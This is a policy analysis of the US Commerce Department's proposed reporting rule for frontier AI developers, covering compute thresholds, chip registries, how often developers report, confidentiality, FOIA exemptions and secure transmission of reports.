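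The rule on discarded branches fits the BIS proposal badly because BIS wanted developers to report their plans, and a developer planning three versions of a model doesn't yet know which two it will abandon. The European Commission is stricter and counts even the compute used to generate synthetic data that the developer discards. The forum's companies have an obvious interest in a narrow count, but most of their exclusions are sensible for measuring a finished model. The forum would prefer to move to capability thresholds once reliable ones exist.

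### A registry of chips

Even with an agreed method, a developer could report a false total or report nothing. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, wanted BIS to have an independent record to compare with the reports. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) sets out the institute's plan for a registry of large collections of advanced chips in the United States.

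Developers would tell BIS what hardware they had used for each training run, and data centres would list their chips by type and number. Chip-makers would report large purchases and who the buyers were. Companies with large clusters would also report sales of a significant number of chips, so that BIS could follow the hardware to its next owner. If a developer claimed to have trained on 20,000 chips but the maker's records showed 60,000 delivered, BIS would know to ask about the difference.

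Chip counts give an upper limit on training compute. At 40% of their peak performance, 20,000 Nvidia H100s perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, so their owner cannot have passed 10^26 in a single quarter with those chips alone. An owner of 100,000 could have, but the registry would not show whether it did, since the same chips can spend the quarter running models for customers. MIRI wanted cluster owners to report how much of their capacity went to training, and to identify large customers even below the reporting threshold, in case someone was dividing up the work to avoid detection.

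Chaudhry proposed standards for on-chip verification as a second check. Some hardware can already help establish roughly where it is or block unauthorised software, and further features could record how a chip had been used. On-chip verification would provide better evidence than a sales record, but it would require much more from manufacturers and owners than a quarterly email does.

Chaudhry's plan has a gap because it takes its definition of a large collection of chips from Biden's order. A cluster well below that size, such as the one used to train Llama 3.1 405B, can still pass 10^26 operations within months. The reports from data centres and chip-makers would have to cover clusters of this size too. Even a perfect registry would only confirm the compute count, so it would not help if the threshold were in the wrong place.

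### Is a crude filter good enough?

Hooker's critique goes further than most of the comments to BIS. She calls current compute thresholds "shortsighted" and expects them to do little to reduce risk. Part of her evidence comes from a public leaderboard of open models, where the average score of the best models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years, and small models regularly beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

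These comparisons are weaker than they look because they use parameter counts, which don't determine compute on their own. By the usual formula, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes as many operations as training one with 176 billion parameters on about 680 billion tokens. A small model may therefore beat a large one because it was trained on more data. But Hooker also shows that better data and training methods reduce the compute a model needs, and this argument doesn't depend on the leaderboard.

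Hooker's stronger example comes from biology. The model xTrimoPGLM already exceeded the order's lower threshold for biological models by a factor of six, but she saw no sign that it was riskier than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set, regardless of what the model could do in biology.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what the thresholds were for. They accept that the link from compute to danger is loose, because it is a chain of correlations. More compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater ability, and greater ability with greater risk. They therefore use compute only as an initial filter. American environmental regulators similarly check first whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration, and carry out a full risk assessment only if it does.

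Treating the threshold as a first filter is a good defence against the complaint that it catches harmless models, since a filter is supposed to catch too much and the next stage can exclude them. But it does little about harmful models that fall below the threshold, because they never reach the next stage. Hooker's evidence about small models mostly concerns this second error. The natural response is to set a low reporting threshold and accept more unnecessary reports, which are a small burden. Heim and Koessler's principle that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds also supports a low threshold for reporting.

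They also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. This expectation held up less well. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and Ball and Ramakrishnan write that by July 2025 practically every other leading developer had adopted its approach.

Hooker would replace the fixed number with a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. A percentile has the advantage of updating automatically. But if a rule covers the top 5% of this year's models, a developer cannot know in January whether it is covered, because that depends on what its competitors release by December. Using last year's models would solve this but introduce some delay. The regulator would still need reasonably complete figures for all models, including those from developers with no duty to report.

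### Companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would stop trying to pick out the dangerous models and pick out the companies that build them. In their sample wording, a developer is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. (Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office.)

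Supporters of a spending threshold argue partly that compute is hard to count. A rule would have to say whether to count the work lost when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and whether training ever ends for a model that keeps learning while customers use it. It would also have to say whether a model is covered if it needs little compute because it uses a more efficient design that a covered model discovered. Lawmakers could settle these questions, but different states might settle them differently, and the answers would soon be outdated. The list of companies that spend a billion dollars a year on AI changes much more slowly.

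A company trigger also covers dangers that do not come from any single model. For example, a spy could steal an algorithm that lets a foreign laboratory train its own powerful models. Dozens of small models working together might also be as dangerous as one large model, even though each is far below the compute threshold.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that company-based thresholds can bring in huge firms from other industries that are only trying AI out. This is a fair objection to a test of total revenue, which California and New York use alongside compute for some duties. It applies less to the billion-dollar trigger, which counts only spending on advanced AI. The trigger's more serious weakness is that it will miss a small company that builds something dangerous for far less than a billion dollars. That may eventually happen if the cost of a given ability falls as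 fast as MIRI's figure implies, and a compute test would miss the company too.

A spending test also doesn't determine when a company must report. BIS could use it to identify which companies to cover, but would still need regular reporting dates or a trigger during training to learn of a particular model in time. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for mixtures, including a trigger based on models combined with duties that cover the whole company. The BIS draft already worked somewhat like this. One training run above 10^26 operations would have required the company to notify BIS, and the follow-up questions could then have covered its other dual-use models, including those trained with less compute.

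### The threshold in 2025 and 2026

The first model that Epoch AI places above 10^26 operations is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, five months after BIS published its draft. Extrapolating from the trend, Epoch projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast of 81 by the end of 2028. One company may have many of these models, so the number of companies reporting to BIS would have grown more slowly. Still, the critics were right that a fixed threshold would come to cover models well behind the frontier. The highest estimate at the start of December 2026 was about 9.4 × 10^26, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data.

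Outsiders can no longer estimate training compute with much confidence. Our World in Data notes that about half of the 1,102 models Epoch AI classes as notable have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. When a developer discloses nothing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. That is reasonable for a database, but such estimates can't show how well compute predicts ability, because they are themselves based on ability. The secrecy also strengthens the case for compulsory reports, since an authority that couldn't require companies to disclose their compute would have to guess too.

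On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders generally overestimated its training compute. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, adds that McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the totals include post-training. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply to the post that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models to be above the threshold.

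Even so, this is the best evidence yet that highly capable models can be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, as the Center for Data Innovation had warned. Under the BIS draft, one larger run would probably have required Anthropic to report anyway. But a developer that kept every run below the threshold would have had nothing to report, however capable its models were.

Anthropic's proposal is close to MIRI's. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. Applying MIRI's halving time to 10^26 gives almost the same number, about 1.05 × 10^25, 26 months after MIRI's letter to BIS. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

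The lower threshold makes checking harder. Running at 40% of their peak speed, about 2,900 H100s can perform 10^25 operations in 100 days, so a registry would have to follow clusters about one thirty-fifth the size of those BIS proposed to track. The lower threshold would also cover many more models. Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

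## The dispute over how often and how fast to report

How often a developer must report determines how out of date the government's information can be. BIS proposed quarterly notifications, each covering plans for the next six months. It said in the Federal Register that this schedule would give the government timely information and let companies plan around fixed dates. Business groups replied that four reports a year was too much work. Several research and advocacy groups accepted the quarterly schedule for routine reports but also wanted developers to report surprises much faster.

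### How much work is a report?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, asked for annual reports. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) and CCIA, in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, asked for half-yearly or annual ones. CCIA also wanted companies to have 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's follow-up questions. According to Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Anthropic asked for half-yearly reports and more time to answer. Bullock found no leading developer that objected to compulsory reporting as such.

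All three associations disputed the same figure. BIS had estimated that the survey would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies concerned, of which it thought there were at most 15:

5,000 hours ÷ 15 companies ≈ 333 hours per company per year

333 hours ÷ 4 reports ≈ 83 hours per report

BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year, shared among 15 companies, comes to 333 hours each, or about 83 per report. One person working full time could do a report in about two weeks. The Chamber calls 333 hours the maximum BIS expected for each company, but it is the minimum, because 15 was the most companies BIS expected to report. If only five companies shared the 5,000 hours, each would spend 1,000 a year, or 250 per report.

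The Chamber lists five groups that would have to contribute: computing infrastructure operators, model developers, evaluators and red-teamers, business teams that forecast customers' computing needs, and the lawyers who support them all. Split evenly, 83 hours is about two working days per group, which does look low for a report on training plans, security, model weights and test results.

But none of the three associations gave its own estimate of the hours. The Chamber had surveyed its members and SIIA cited its members' experience, so either could presumably have given a rough range. BIS also didn't show how it had reached 5,000 hours. The comments show only that the companies expected the true figure to be higher.

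Reporting could cost much more than BIS estimated and still be cheap compared with training. The Center for AI Policy, which supported the quarterly schedule, made this point in general terms. If staff time costs $200 an hour, BIS's estimate of 333 hours comes to about $67,000. Ten times that would still be about 1% of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimate for the chips in one run at the threshold. Cost is therefore a weak argument against quarterly reports. The companies have a better argument, which is that the people involved are scarce and answering BIS's questions takes red-team specialists away from testing models.

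SIIA also worried about the effect on start-ups, but few of them could pay for a training run of 10^26 operations, and those that only build on someone else's model would not have had to report.

A longer interval would reduce only the work that recurs with every report, such as coordinating the teams and getting legal approval. The rest of the work depends on how many models the company trained and tested. Moving from quarterly to annual reports would cut 333 hours to 83 if all the work recurred with each report, but it would save nothing if all the work depended on activity, because the annual report would be four times as long. The associations' comments don't separate the two kinds of work.

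What BIS asks probably matters more than how often or how fast companies must report. Chaudhry, writing for the Future of Life Institute, wanted all the raw data from red-team tests, including odd results that companies might discard as one-offs, and anonymised profiles of the testers. MIRI suggested dozens of questions, on subjects ranging from each cluster's electricity use to employees who had recently left. Adding these would make 83 hours look even less realistic. CCIA wanted BIS to collect only essential data and to develop a standard questionnaire through open consultation. A standard questionnaire would also help companies meet deadlines, because they would know the questions in advance and could start gathering answers early.

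All three associations found it unclear whether a company would have to report again on a cluster or model it had already reported and was simply still using. This was easy to fix, and CCIA proposed a short confirmation instead of a new detailed report. BIS had already promised in the preamble a "simple notification" for companies with nothing to add, but the legal text provided one only for companies with no covered activities.

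CCIA and SIIA warned that BIS itself might struggle with the volume, and the Center for AI Policy also thought the scheme would depend on sufficient resources. Fifteen companies reporting quarterly would produce 60 reports a year, more than one a week, and BIS staff would have to understand each of them. If they had no time to read a report before the next one arrived, quarterly reporting would be no more timely than half-yearly reporting.

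The 60-day deadline would suit only a system in which companies reported less often than quarterly. If BIS sent questions a week after an April notification, the answers would be due on 21 June instead of 22 May. With one round of corrections, one of clarifications and a week for BIS at each step, the exchange would last until 26 July, after the next quarterly notification was due. CCIA's position was consistent, because it asked for less frequent reports as well as the longer deadline. But many training runs would be over before BIS had complete answers about them.

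### Reports when something happens

Most of the groups that worried about delay wanted ad hoc reports rather than more regular ones, but they differed on which events should trigger them.

MIRI would require an additional report when a company departs from its stated plans or something significant and unexpected happens mid-quarter. Its main example is a company that unexpectedly decides to train a model above the threshold. That company would have to tell BIS promptly, for example within one business week.

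Chaudhry proposed that companies report an unforeseen dangerous ability within one week of discovering it, and describe it again in their next quarterly report. An ability would count as unforeseen if nobody would reasonably have expected it from the company's planned activities. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, would give companies five days to report any major improvement in capabilities with imminent implications for national defence.

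The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wanted BIS to be able to request a report whenever it needed one. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, it was concerned that a quarterly report might miss rapid breakthroughs. The youth organisation Encode Justice, in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, suggested a narrower power to request reports during the two weeks before or after a large training run and the two weeks before a public release. It cited press reports that a leading developer had given its safety team nine days to test a new model, and that the team judged the model unsafe after the launch. It noted that under the quarterly schedule, BIS might not have learned of this for two and a half months.

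MIRI's example is the easiest to apply, because it depends on a decision and an operation count, and a company will have records of both. "Discovery" is vaguer, because a tester may see a strange result on Monday and need three weeks to establish that it is real, and the proposal does not specify which day starts the clock. A company could also claim that it had expected the ability. Under Palisade Research's wording, a developer would have to judge what is imminent for national defence, which BIS or the Defense Department could judge much better. The last two triggers give companies some reason to test less thoroughly, the problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan raise about capability thresholds.

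A power to request reports avoids these difficulties but works only if BIS knows when to ask. The draft required companies to notify BIS of training runs and clusters but not release dates, so BIS would first have had to find out when a release was coming. Employees could help with this, and IAPS, Chaudhry and Palisade Research all wanted a channel for staff to contact BIS directly. Palisade Research also proposed quarterly interviews with employees from several teams.

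BIS arguably had some of this power already, since it had sent its January 2024 survey under the Defense Production Act without a regular schedule. Under the draft rule, however, BIS would send its questions after a company notified it.

### A training run between two notifications

A cluster at BIS's hardware threshold, running at 40% of its peak, can perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Suppose a company that owns one files its notification on 15 April, then decides the next day to start a training run it had not planned. The run passes 10^26 operations in mid-May, and the next notification is due two months later, on 15 July. If BIS takes a week to send its questions and the company takes the full 30 days to answer, BIS learns the details on 21 August. BIS would first hear of the run five months after it ended if notifications were half-yearly, in April and October, and eleven months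 after it ended if they were annual.

This is close to the worst case, because most large runs take two to four months and a company can rarely free 100,000 chips overnight. For a more typical case, we can assume that an unplanned run is equally likely to start on any day. If notifications are *T* days apart and the run lasts *L* days, the chance that it ends before the next notification is (*T* − *L*) ÷ *T*, or zero if the run is longer than the interval.

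| Length of run | Quarterly | Half-yearly | Annual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 days | 68% | 84% | 92% |
| 60 days | 34% | 67% | 84% |
| 120 days | 0% | 34% | 67% |

The formula also helps to explain why MIRI wanted the interval between reports to be proportional to the typical length of large training runs. If the interval is no longer than the run, the chance is zero, because every run is still going when a notification is due. MIRI did not say what the proportion should be. At a one-to-one ratio, three-month runs would mean quarterly reports and 29-day runs would mean roughly monthly ones. MIRI also wanted BIS to track the accuracy of developers' six-month forecasts of their own activities.

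MIRI also worried that start dates would not be random, because a fixed calendar might encourage a company to begin a risky run just after reporting. The six-month look-ahead limits this. A company that has already planned the run by 15 April must report it then, so to avoid reporting it, the company would have to lie or put off the formal decision until the next day. The draft did not define a plan, so such a delay would have been hard to prove.

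An ad hoc report would shorten the gap. With one business week to report, the company in the example would have to write to BIS by 23 April, when the run is about a quarter complete. But if it then had 30 days to answer questions, the answers could still arrive after training had finished. Ad hoc reports therefore also need a shorter deadline for answers. BIS could have applied the seven-day deadline it set for clarifications.

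The Chamber's annual schedule also conflicts with the six-month look-ahead. A notification each April would cover plans only up to October, so even a run planned well in advance for the following six months could go unreported until it was over. To close this gap, BIS would have to extend the look-ahead to a year, but MIRI pointed out that developers already find it difficult to know their plans six months ahead.

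### How much changes in a quarter

In 2024 the commenters could only guess how quickly a report would become outdated, but there is better evidence now. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models for the nonprofit METR and concluded that abilities useful for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. One of METR's measures is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. The tasks are mostly in software. METR describes the trend by a doubling time, so growth compounds between reports. If horizons grew by half every quarter, to take a purely illustrative rate, they would be about five times as long after a year, and an annual report would fall much further behind than a quarterly one.

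The trend seems more reliable than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which may have biased the results.

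Time horizons are more relevant to BIS's questions about finding and exploiting software flaws than to its questions about biological weapons. They don't measure whether a model can help someone make such a weapon, so a doubling doesn't mean twice the danger.

Progress inside a company may also have accelerated since BIS wrote its draft. In November 2026, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If that is right, BIS would now need a report every six or seven weeks for each to cover as much progress as a quarterly report would have covered in the earlier period. Across METR's range, the interval would be between one month and ten weeks.

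Outsiders can't check that estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was withholding information that could help other developers move faster. A confidential report to government could include such evidence, if the company trusted the government to protect it.

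Faster progress does not necessarily call for more frequent scheduled reports. At BIS's figure of 83 hours per report, monthly reporting would take each company about 1,000 hours a year, and the reports would contain little in months when little had changed. Ad hoc reports take time mainly when something has happened. They also suit improvements from post-training, which MIRI noted can arrive much faster than a new large model.

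### Fewer full reports, with exceptions

Combining regular and ad hoc reports could have met most of both sides' concerns. CCIA, SIIA and Anthropic asked for or would have accepted half-yearly reports. MIRI preferred quarterly ones but objected outright only to reporting less often than every six months. Of the commenters who asked for a slower schedule, only the Chamber insisted on annual reports. A half-yearly report on the six months ahead would cover every planned run once, and a short notice within a week would cover any unplanned ones.

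On BIS's figures, two full reports a year would take about 167 hours. If a company also sent three notices and spent ten hours on each, the total would be just under 200 hours, compared with 333 under the quarterly schedule. A half-yearly report would probably take longer to write than a quarterly one, which would reduce the saving.

Nobody proposed this exact bargain. The three associations, MIRI and Chaudhry all dated their comments 11 October 2024, the last day BIS accepted them, so they could not respond to one another. The companies might well have resisted ad hoc duties, because they valued predictability and would have had to keep someone ready to meet a one-week deadline. They would have had least reason to object to giving notice of an unplanned run above the threshold, since the company decides when to start one.

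Unexpected abilities are harder to handle. BIS could have published a short list of test results that require a notice, such as a model breaking into a defended computer network without help, and set the deadline to run from when the company confirmed the result. Such a list would have missed dangers nobody had thought of, so BIS would still have needed the power to ask questions between reports, and people inside the companies willing to tell it when to ask.

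## How to store what companies submit, and who may see it

The government would have learned more from more detailed and frequent reports, but BIS would also have had more information to protect. BIS left most of the arrangements for this open in its Federal Register notice. Companies would send notifications to an ordinary email address, and BIS would then tell each one how to file its detailed answers. Trade associations and safety groups both asked for better security, but they disagreed about how much BIS should collect and who else should read it.

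### What a thief would gain

A company's first notification would be of little use to a spy, although a competitor or stock trader might like to know six months ahead that a very large training run was coming. The company's answers to BIS's questions would be far more useful.

Large data centres show up in planning records and satellite images, but a satellite image doesn't show which building holds the weights of an unreleased model or how the company guards them. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) suggested that each company fill in a checklist of the security measures it had and had not adopted, following the five security levels in a RAND report on protecting weights. The bureau could use the checklist to compare companies quickly, but a thief who obtained it could look at the measures marked "not adopted" to find ways in.

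MIRI's proposed questions would also have covered recent break-ins and near misses, the staff authorised to shut down a cluster, and employees who had recently left after working with sensitive information. A foreign intelligence service could use the list of former employees to find people to recruit.

The damage from a theft of red-team results would depend on how detailed they were. Knowing that testers got past a model's safeguards in 12% of attempts would be of little practical use to a thief, but a thief who had the prompts that worked could copy them.

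Unpublished training methods may be the most valuable item companies submit. After a leak, a company can move its weights and change its security, but it can't take back a more efficient training method that a rival has learned. A stolen method that halves the compute needed for a given ability is worth about eight months of ordinary progress, based on MIRI's figure for how long such a halving normally takes.

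Storing comparable answers from as many as 15 companies in one place adds a risk, because an attacker who got in could look for the company with the weakest security. Even if a company's own security were excellent, the secrets it reported would be only as safe as BIS's computers. The reports would not contain model weights, however, and a thief could also attack the companies directly.

### What the law already protected

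BIS promised companies the protection of section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. The section covers information that the president deems confidential or for which the company supplying it requests confidential treatment. Nobody may publish or disclose this information unless the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Anyone who wilfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

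Under 15 CFR 702.3, reproduced on the *Industrial Base Surveys* page of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), every response to the bureau's industry surveys is confidential, whether or not the company asks. The president delegated the power to release information to the Commerce Secretary, who delegated it to the under secretary who runs BIS (Federal Register, 2015). The official in charge of collecting the reports could therefore also decide to disclose them.

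The 2015 rule expressly separates confidential information from classified information, so labelling a submission confidential does not by itself require the security clearances and separate networks that protect state secrets. The criminal penalty covers only wilful disclosure. It would not apply to an official who falls for a phishing email, and a $10,000 fine will not deter a foreign hacker.

The drafting also left a gap. Section 702.3 covers information submitted "in response to a survey", which the regulations define as a questionnaire or other request that supports an industry study, but a quarterly notification comes before BIS has asked the company anything. The preamble promised that section 702.3 would cover everything submitted under the new rule, but the proposed legal text had no confidentiality clause. BIS could have closed the gap for every company by adding one sentence. A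 company could also have protected its own submissions by requesting confidential treatment in every email, because section 705(d) protects any information obtained under section 705 once the supplier makes that request.

A less obvious weakness is that section 705 is in the part of the act that expires unless Congress renews it. Congress let the expiry date of 30 September 2025 pass and did not extend the act until that November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December 2025 Congress extended it again, to 30 September 2026, according to the service's 2026 report of the same title.

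Section 705 lets the president collect information for two years after the act lapses, but it has no matching provision for keeping that information confidential. The act allows prosecution after a lapse for offences committed before it, but a leak during a lapse would be harder to prosecute. Prosecutors would probably turn to the Trade Secrets Act, a permanent law that makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' secrets without authority.

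### Could someone request the reports under FOIA?

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may ask a federal agency for its records. A requester who is refused can sue in federal district court, which can order the agency to release anything it wrongly withheld (Congressional Research Service, 2020). BIS would have had two main grounds for withholding an AI report.

Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects. According to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 3*, that statute must either leave the agency no discretion over withholding the records or set particular criteria for doing so. Section 705(d) might fail the "no discretion" test, because the president can choose to release the information. It is more likely to pass the criteria test, because the president may release it only for the sake of national defence.

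No court seems to have held that section 705(d) qualifies under Exemption 3. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) does not include it, but this proves little, because the list omits statutes that no court has considered as well as those that courts have rejected. The list does include a good precedent for BIS, the confidentiality clause for export licences, which BIS also administers and which likewise allows release when an official finds it to be in the national interest.

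Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information qualifies as confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Training plans, cluster details and security measures fit this description well. Red-team results are a little less certain to qualify, because a requester could argue that a finding about public danger isn't commercial information. To withhold information under Exemption 4, the agency must also reasonably foresee harm from disclosure, unless another law forbids the disclosure.

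The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already states, on its page about a survey of the space industry, that responses are exempt from FOIA requests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and CCIA still asked for an exemption for the AI reports, and CCIA wanted it written into the rule. SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether there would be one. These requests were reasonable, given the missing clause in the draft and the lack of a court ruling.

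BIS could not have brought submissions under Exemption 3 just by saying so in its rule. Courts decide whether a statute qualifies by looking at its words, not at an agency's interpretation of it, as the U.S. Department of Justice explains in its guide to the exemption. An explicit sentence would still have helped with Exemption 4, as a formal promise of privacy.

Only Congress could have removed the doubt. The same act's section on foreign investment expressly exempts companies' filings from FOIA. A new statute on AI reporting, which the Center for AI Policy wanted, could have done the same, provided it explicitly cited Exemption 3, as Congress has required of such statutes since 2009.

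BIS would probably have won most FOIA cases under one exemption or another. Theft of the submissions was the greater danger, and FOIA exemptions don't prevent it.

### Getting a report to BIS

An ordinary email passes through several servers and then sits in a mailbox, where anyone who gains access can read it. METR wanted BIS to use end-to-end encryption, so that only the sender and the authorised recipient could read a message. Under this proposal, BIS would publish an encryption key for its reporting address and instructions.

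The method uses a pair of keys. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the matching private key, which BIS keeps, can unlock it. A toy version of RSA, a widely used method of this kind, shows how that is possible. Suppose BIS publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. A company that wants to send the number 4 raises it to the power 3, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

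4^3 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31

The company sends 31. BIS raises that to the power 7 and again divides by 33:

31^7 = 27,512,614,111, which leaves a remainder of 4

BIS now has the original number. An eavesdropper who sees 31 and knows the published numbers still needs the 7, and must factor 33 into 3 × 11 to find it. Real keys use numbers more than 600 digits long, which are far harder to factor. To save time, the email program encrypts the message itself with a new random key and uses the published key only to encrypt that random key.

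METR named two standards for encrypting reports, PGP and S/MIME. They differ mainly in how the sender checks that the encryption key belongs to BIS. With S/MIME, an outside authority issues a certificate confirming this, while PGP users often check a short code, called a fingerprint, against a trusted source. If an attacker replaced BIS's key with their own, they could decrypt any reports that companies encrypted with it.

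Encryption of this kind doesn't hide the sender, the recipient or, usually, the subject line. It also doesn't protect a report once an official opens it on an infected computer. METR therefore also recommended secure hardware and software, strict access controls and automated defences against phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away a password or running malicious software.

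SIIA described a common practice in which a sender encrypts an attachment and then emails the password separately. This protects against someone who intercepts only the first message, but both messages end up in the same inbox, so anyone who breaks into that inbox gets both the file and the password. Giving the password by telephone would be safer.

The Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform instead of email. A platform can record who opens each file and withdraw a person's access, which BIS could not do with copies in people's mailboxes. The encryption protects less if the platform's operator holds the keys, because someone who takes over the operator's systems may then be able to read everything.

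SIIA suggested using a portal run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect civilian government networks, as a model. Software suppliers use the portal to confirm that they follow secure development practices. SIIA also wanted BIS to keep the information in an isolated environment, with limits on access and on copying data out.

| Method | If someone copies BIS's mailbox | If someone takes over an authorised official's computer |
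|---|---|---|
| Ordinary email | Everything is readable | Everything is readable |
| Encrypted attachment, password in a second email | Everything is readable | Everything is readable |
| End-to-end encryption | Contents stay locked unless the private key is stolen too | The intruder can read what the official can unlock |
| Portal in an isolated environment | The reports are not there | The intruder can view what the official may view, but bulk copying is harder |

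The best arrangement would probably have combined encrypted email for the short notifications with an isolated portal for the answers. BIS already had an electronic system for presenting its industry surveys, which would have given it a starting point. CCIA wanted the rule to set out the security protocols. That would have reassured companies, but BIS would then have had to amend the rule whenever it changed the protocols. BIS could have avoided this by putting the general duties in the rule and the technical details in the instructions.

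### Two break-ins

SIIA referred to recent breaches of government-held information without naming any. One of the most relevant was at the Commerce Department, where hackers whom US officials linked to China read Secretary Gina Raimondo's email in May and June 2023. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, counted 22 organisations and more than 500 people among the hackers' victims. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

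The intruders had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. With it they could forge the digital tokens that Microsoft's servers use to confirm a user has already logged in, so they needed no passwords. Neither better phishing defences at the Commerce Department nor strict rules about which officials could open the mailbox would have made a difference. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it was checking detailed access logs, which Microsoft then supplied only to customers who paid extra.

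The forged tokens opened mailboxes, but they would not have unlocked end-to-end encrypted messages whose private key was stored elsewhere, such as on an official's smart card. This case strongly supports METR's proposal and SIIA's objection to emailed passwords.

The other break-in involved a CISA portal, though not the one SIIA recommended. Chemical plants had used this portal, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, to submit assessments of their weaknesses and plans for protecting their sites, which is close to what BIS wanted from AI developers. In January 2024 an intruder got in through an Ivanti remote-access device and installed software to control the device. Four days before the intrusion began, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in Ivanti's products.

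CISA told the companies in June 2024 that it had found no evidence of stolen data. That does not prove that nothing was stolen, and CISA warned them that someone might have seen their submissions. But the break-in at the edge of the system did not automatically expose the records inside, because they were encrypted, the intruder lacked the kind of access needed to reach the keys, and further controls separated the different applications.

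The law behind the chemical-security programme expired in July 2023, about six months before the intrusion. CISA could no longer require plants to report, but it still held what they had sent. BIS could have faced the same problem with old AI reports after the reporting rule, or the Defense Production Act itself, lapsed. Deleting old reports on a schedule, as far as federal record-keeping law allowed, would have reduced the risk.

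Even a well-defended government office is a plausible target, so BIS would have had to plan for an intruder getting in. Neither case suggests that the government should collect nothing, since companies suffer break-ins too, and the key in the Commerce case was Microsoft's.

### Collecting less

Collecting less information would reduce what could be stolen from BIS. CCIA and SIIA both asked for data minimisation, which means collecting no more than the stated purpose requires. SIIA would have limited the records to those "narrowly tailored" to the national defence concerns in the proposal. OpenAI's comment, as Bullock describes it, also asked BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure and verify that safe, reliable and effective AI remained available. The limit on use would matter even if BIS's security were perfect, because a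 company might answer more frankly if it knew that its answers would not be used in an unrelated investigation.

The law already required a mild form of minimisation. Before BIS sends a survey, it must establish the survey's scope and purpose and check that adequate data isn't already available from another authoritative source. The White House budget office also checks that BIS's surveys collect only what the study needs. However, almost any question about a leading AI model would fit the purpose BIS described, which was to have the most accurate and up-to-date information for policy decisions about the industry and the national defence.

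Companies could leave some details out of their reports without making them much less useful. To judge whether a model's safeguards are weak, BIS needs to know how often attacks succeeded and what kind they were, but usually not the exact prompts. To know that progress has accelerated, it needs the size of an efficiency gain, but not how the company achieved it. Security is harder to summarise, because a company that writes "our weights are well protected" has told BIS almost nothing. BIS's survey rules reflect this problem by treating a response as inadequate if it gives only aggregate information when BIS asked for specifics.

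BIS could have read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices instead of keeping copies, since Section 705 allows the government to inspect records and premises. Reading them on site would have taken more staff time and made it harder to compare companies, but training methods and detailed security plans would have stayed with the company.

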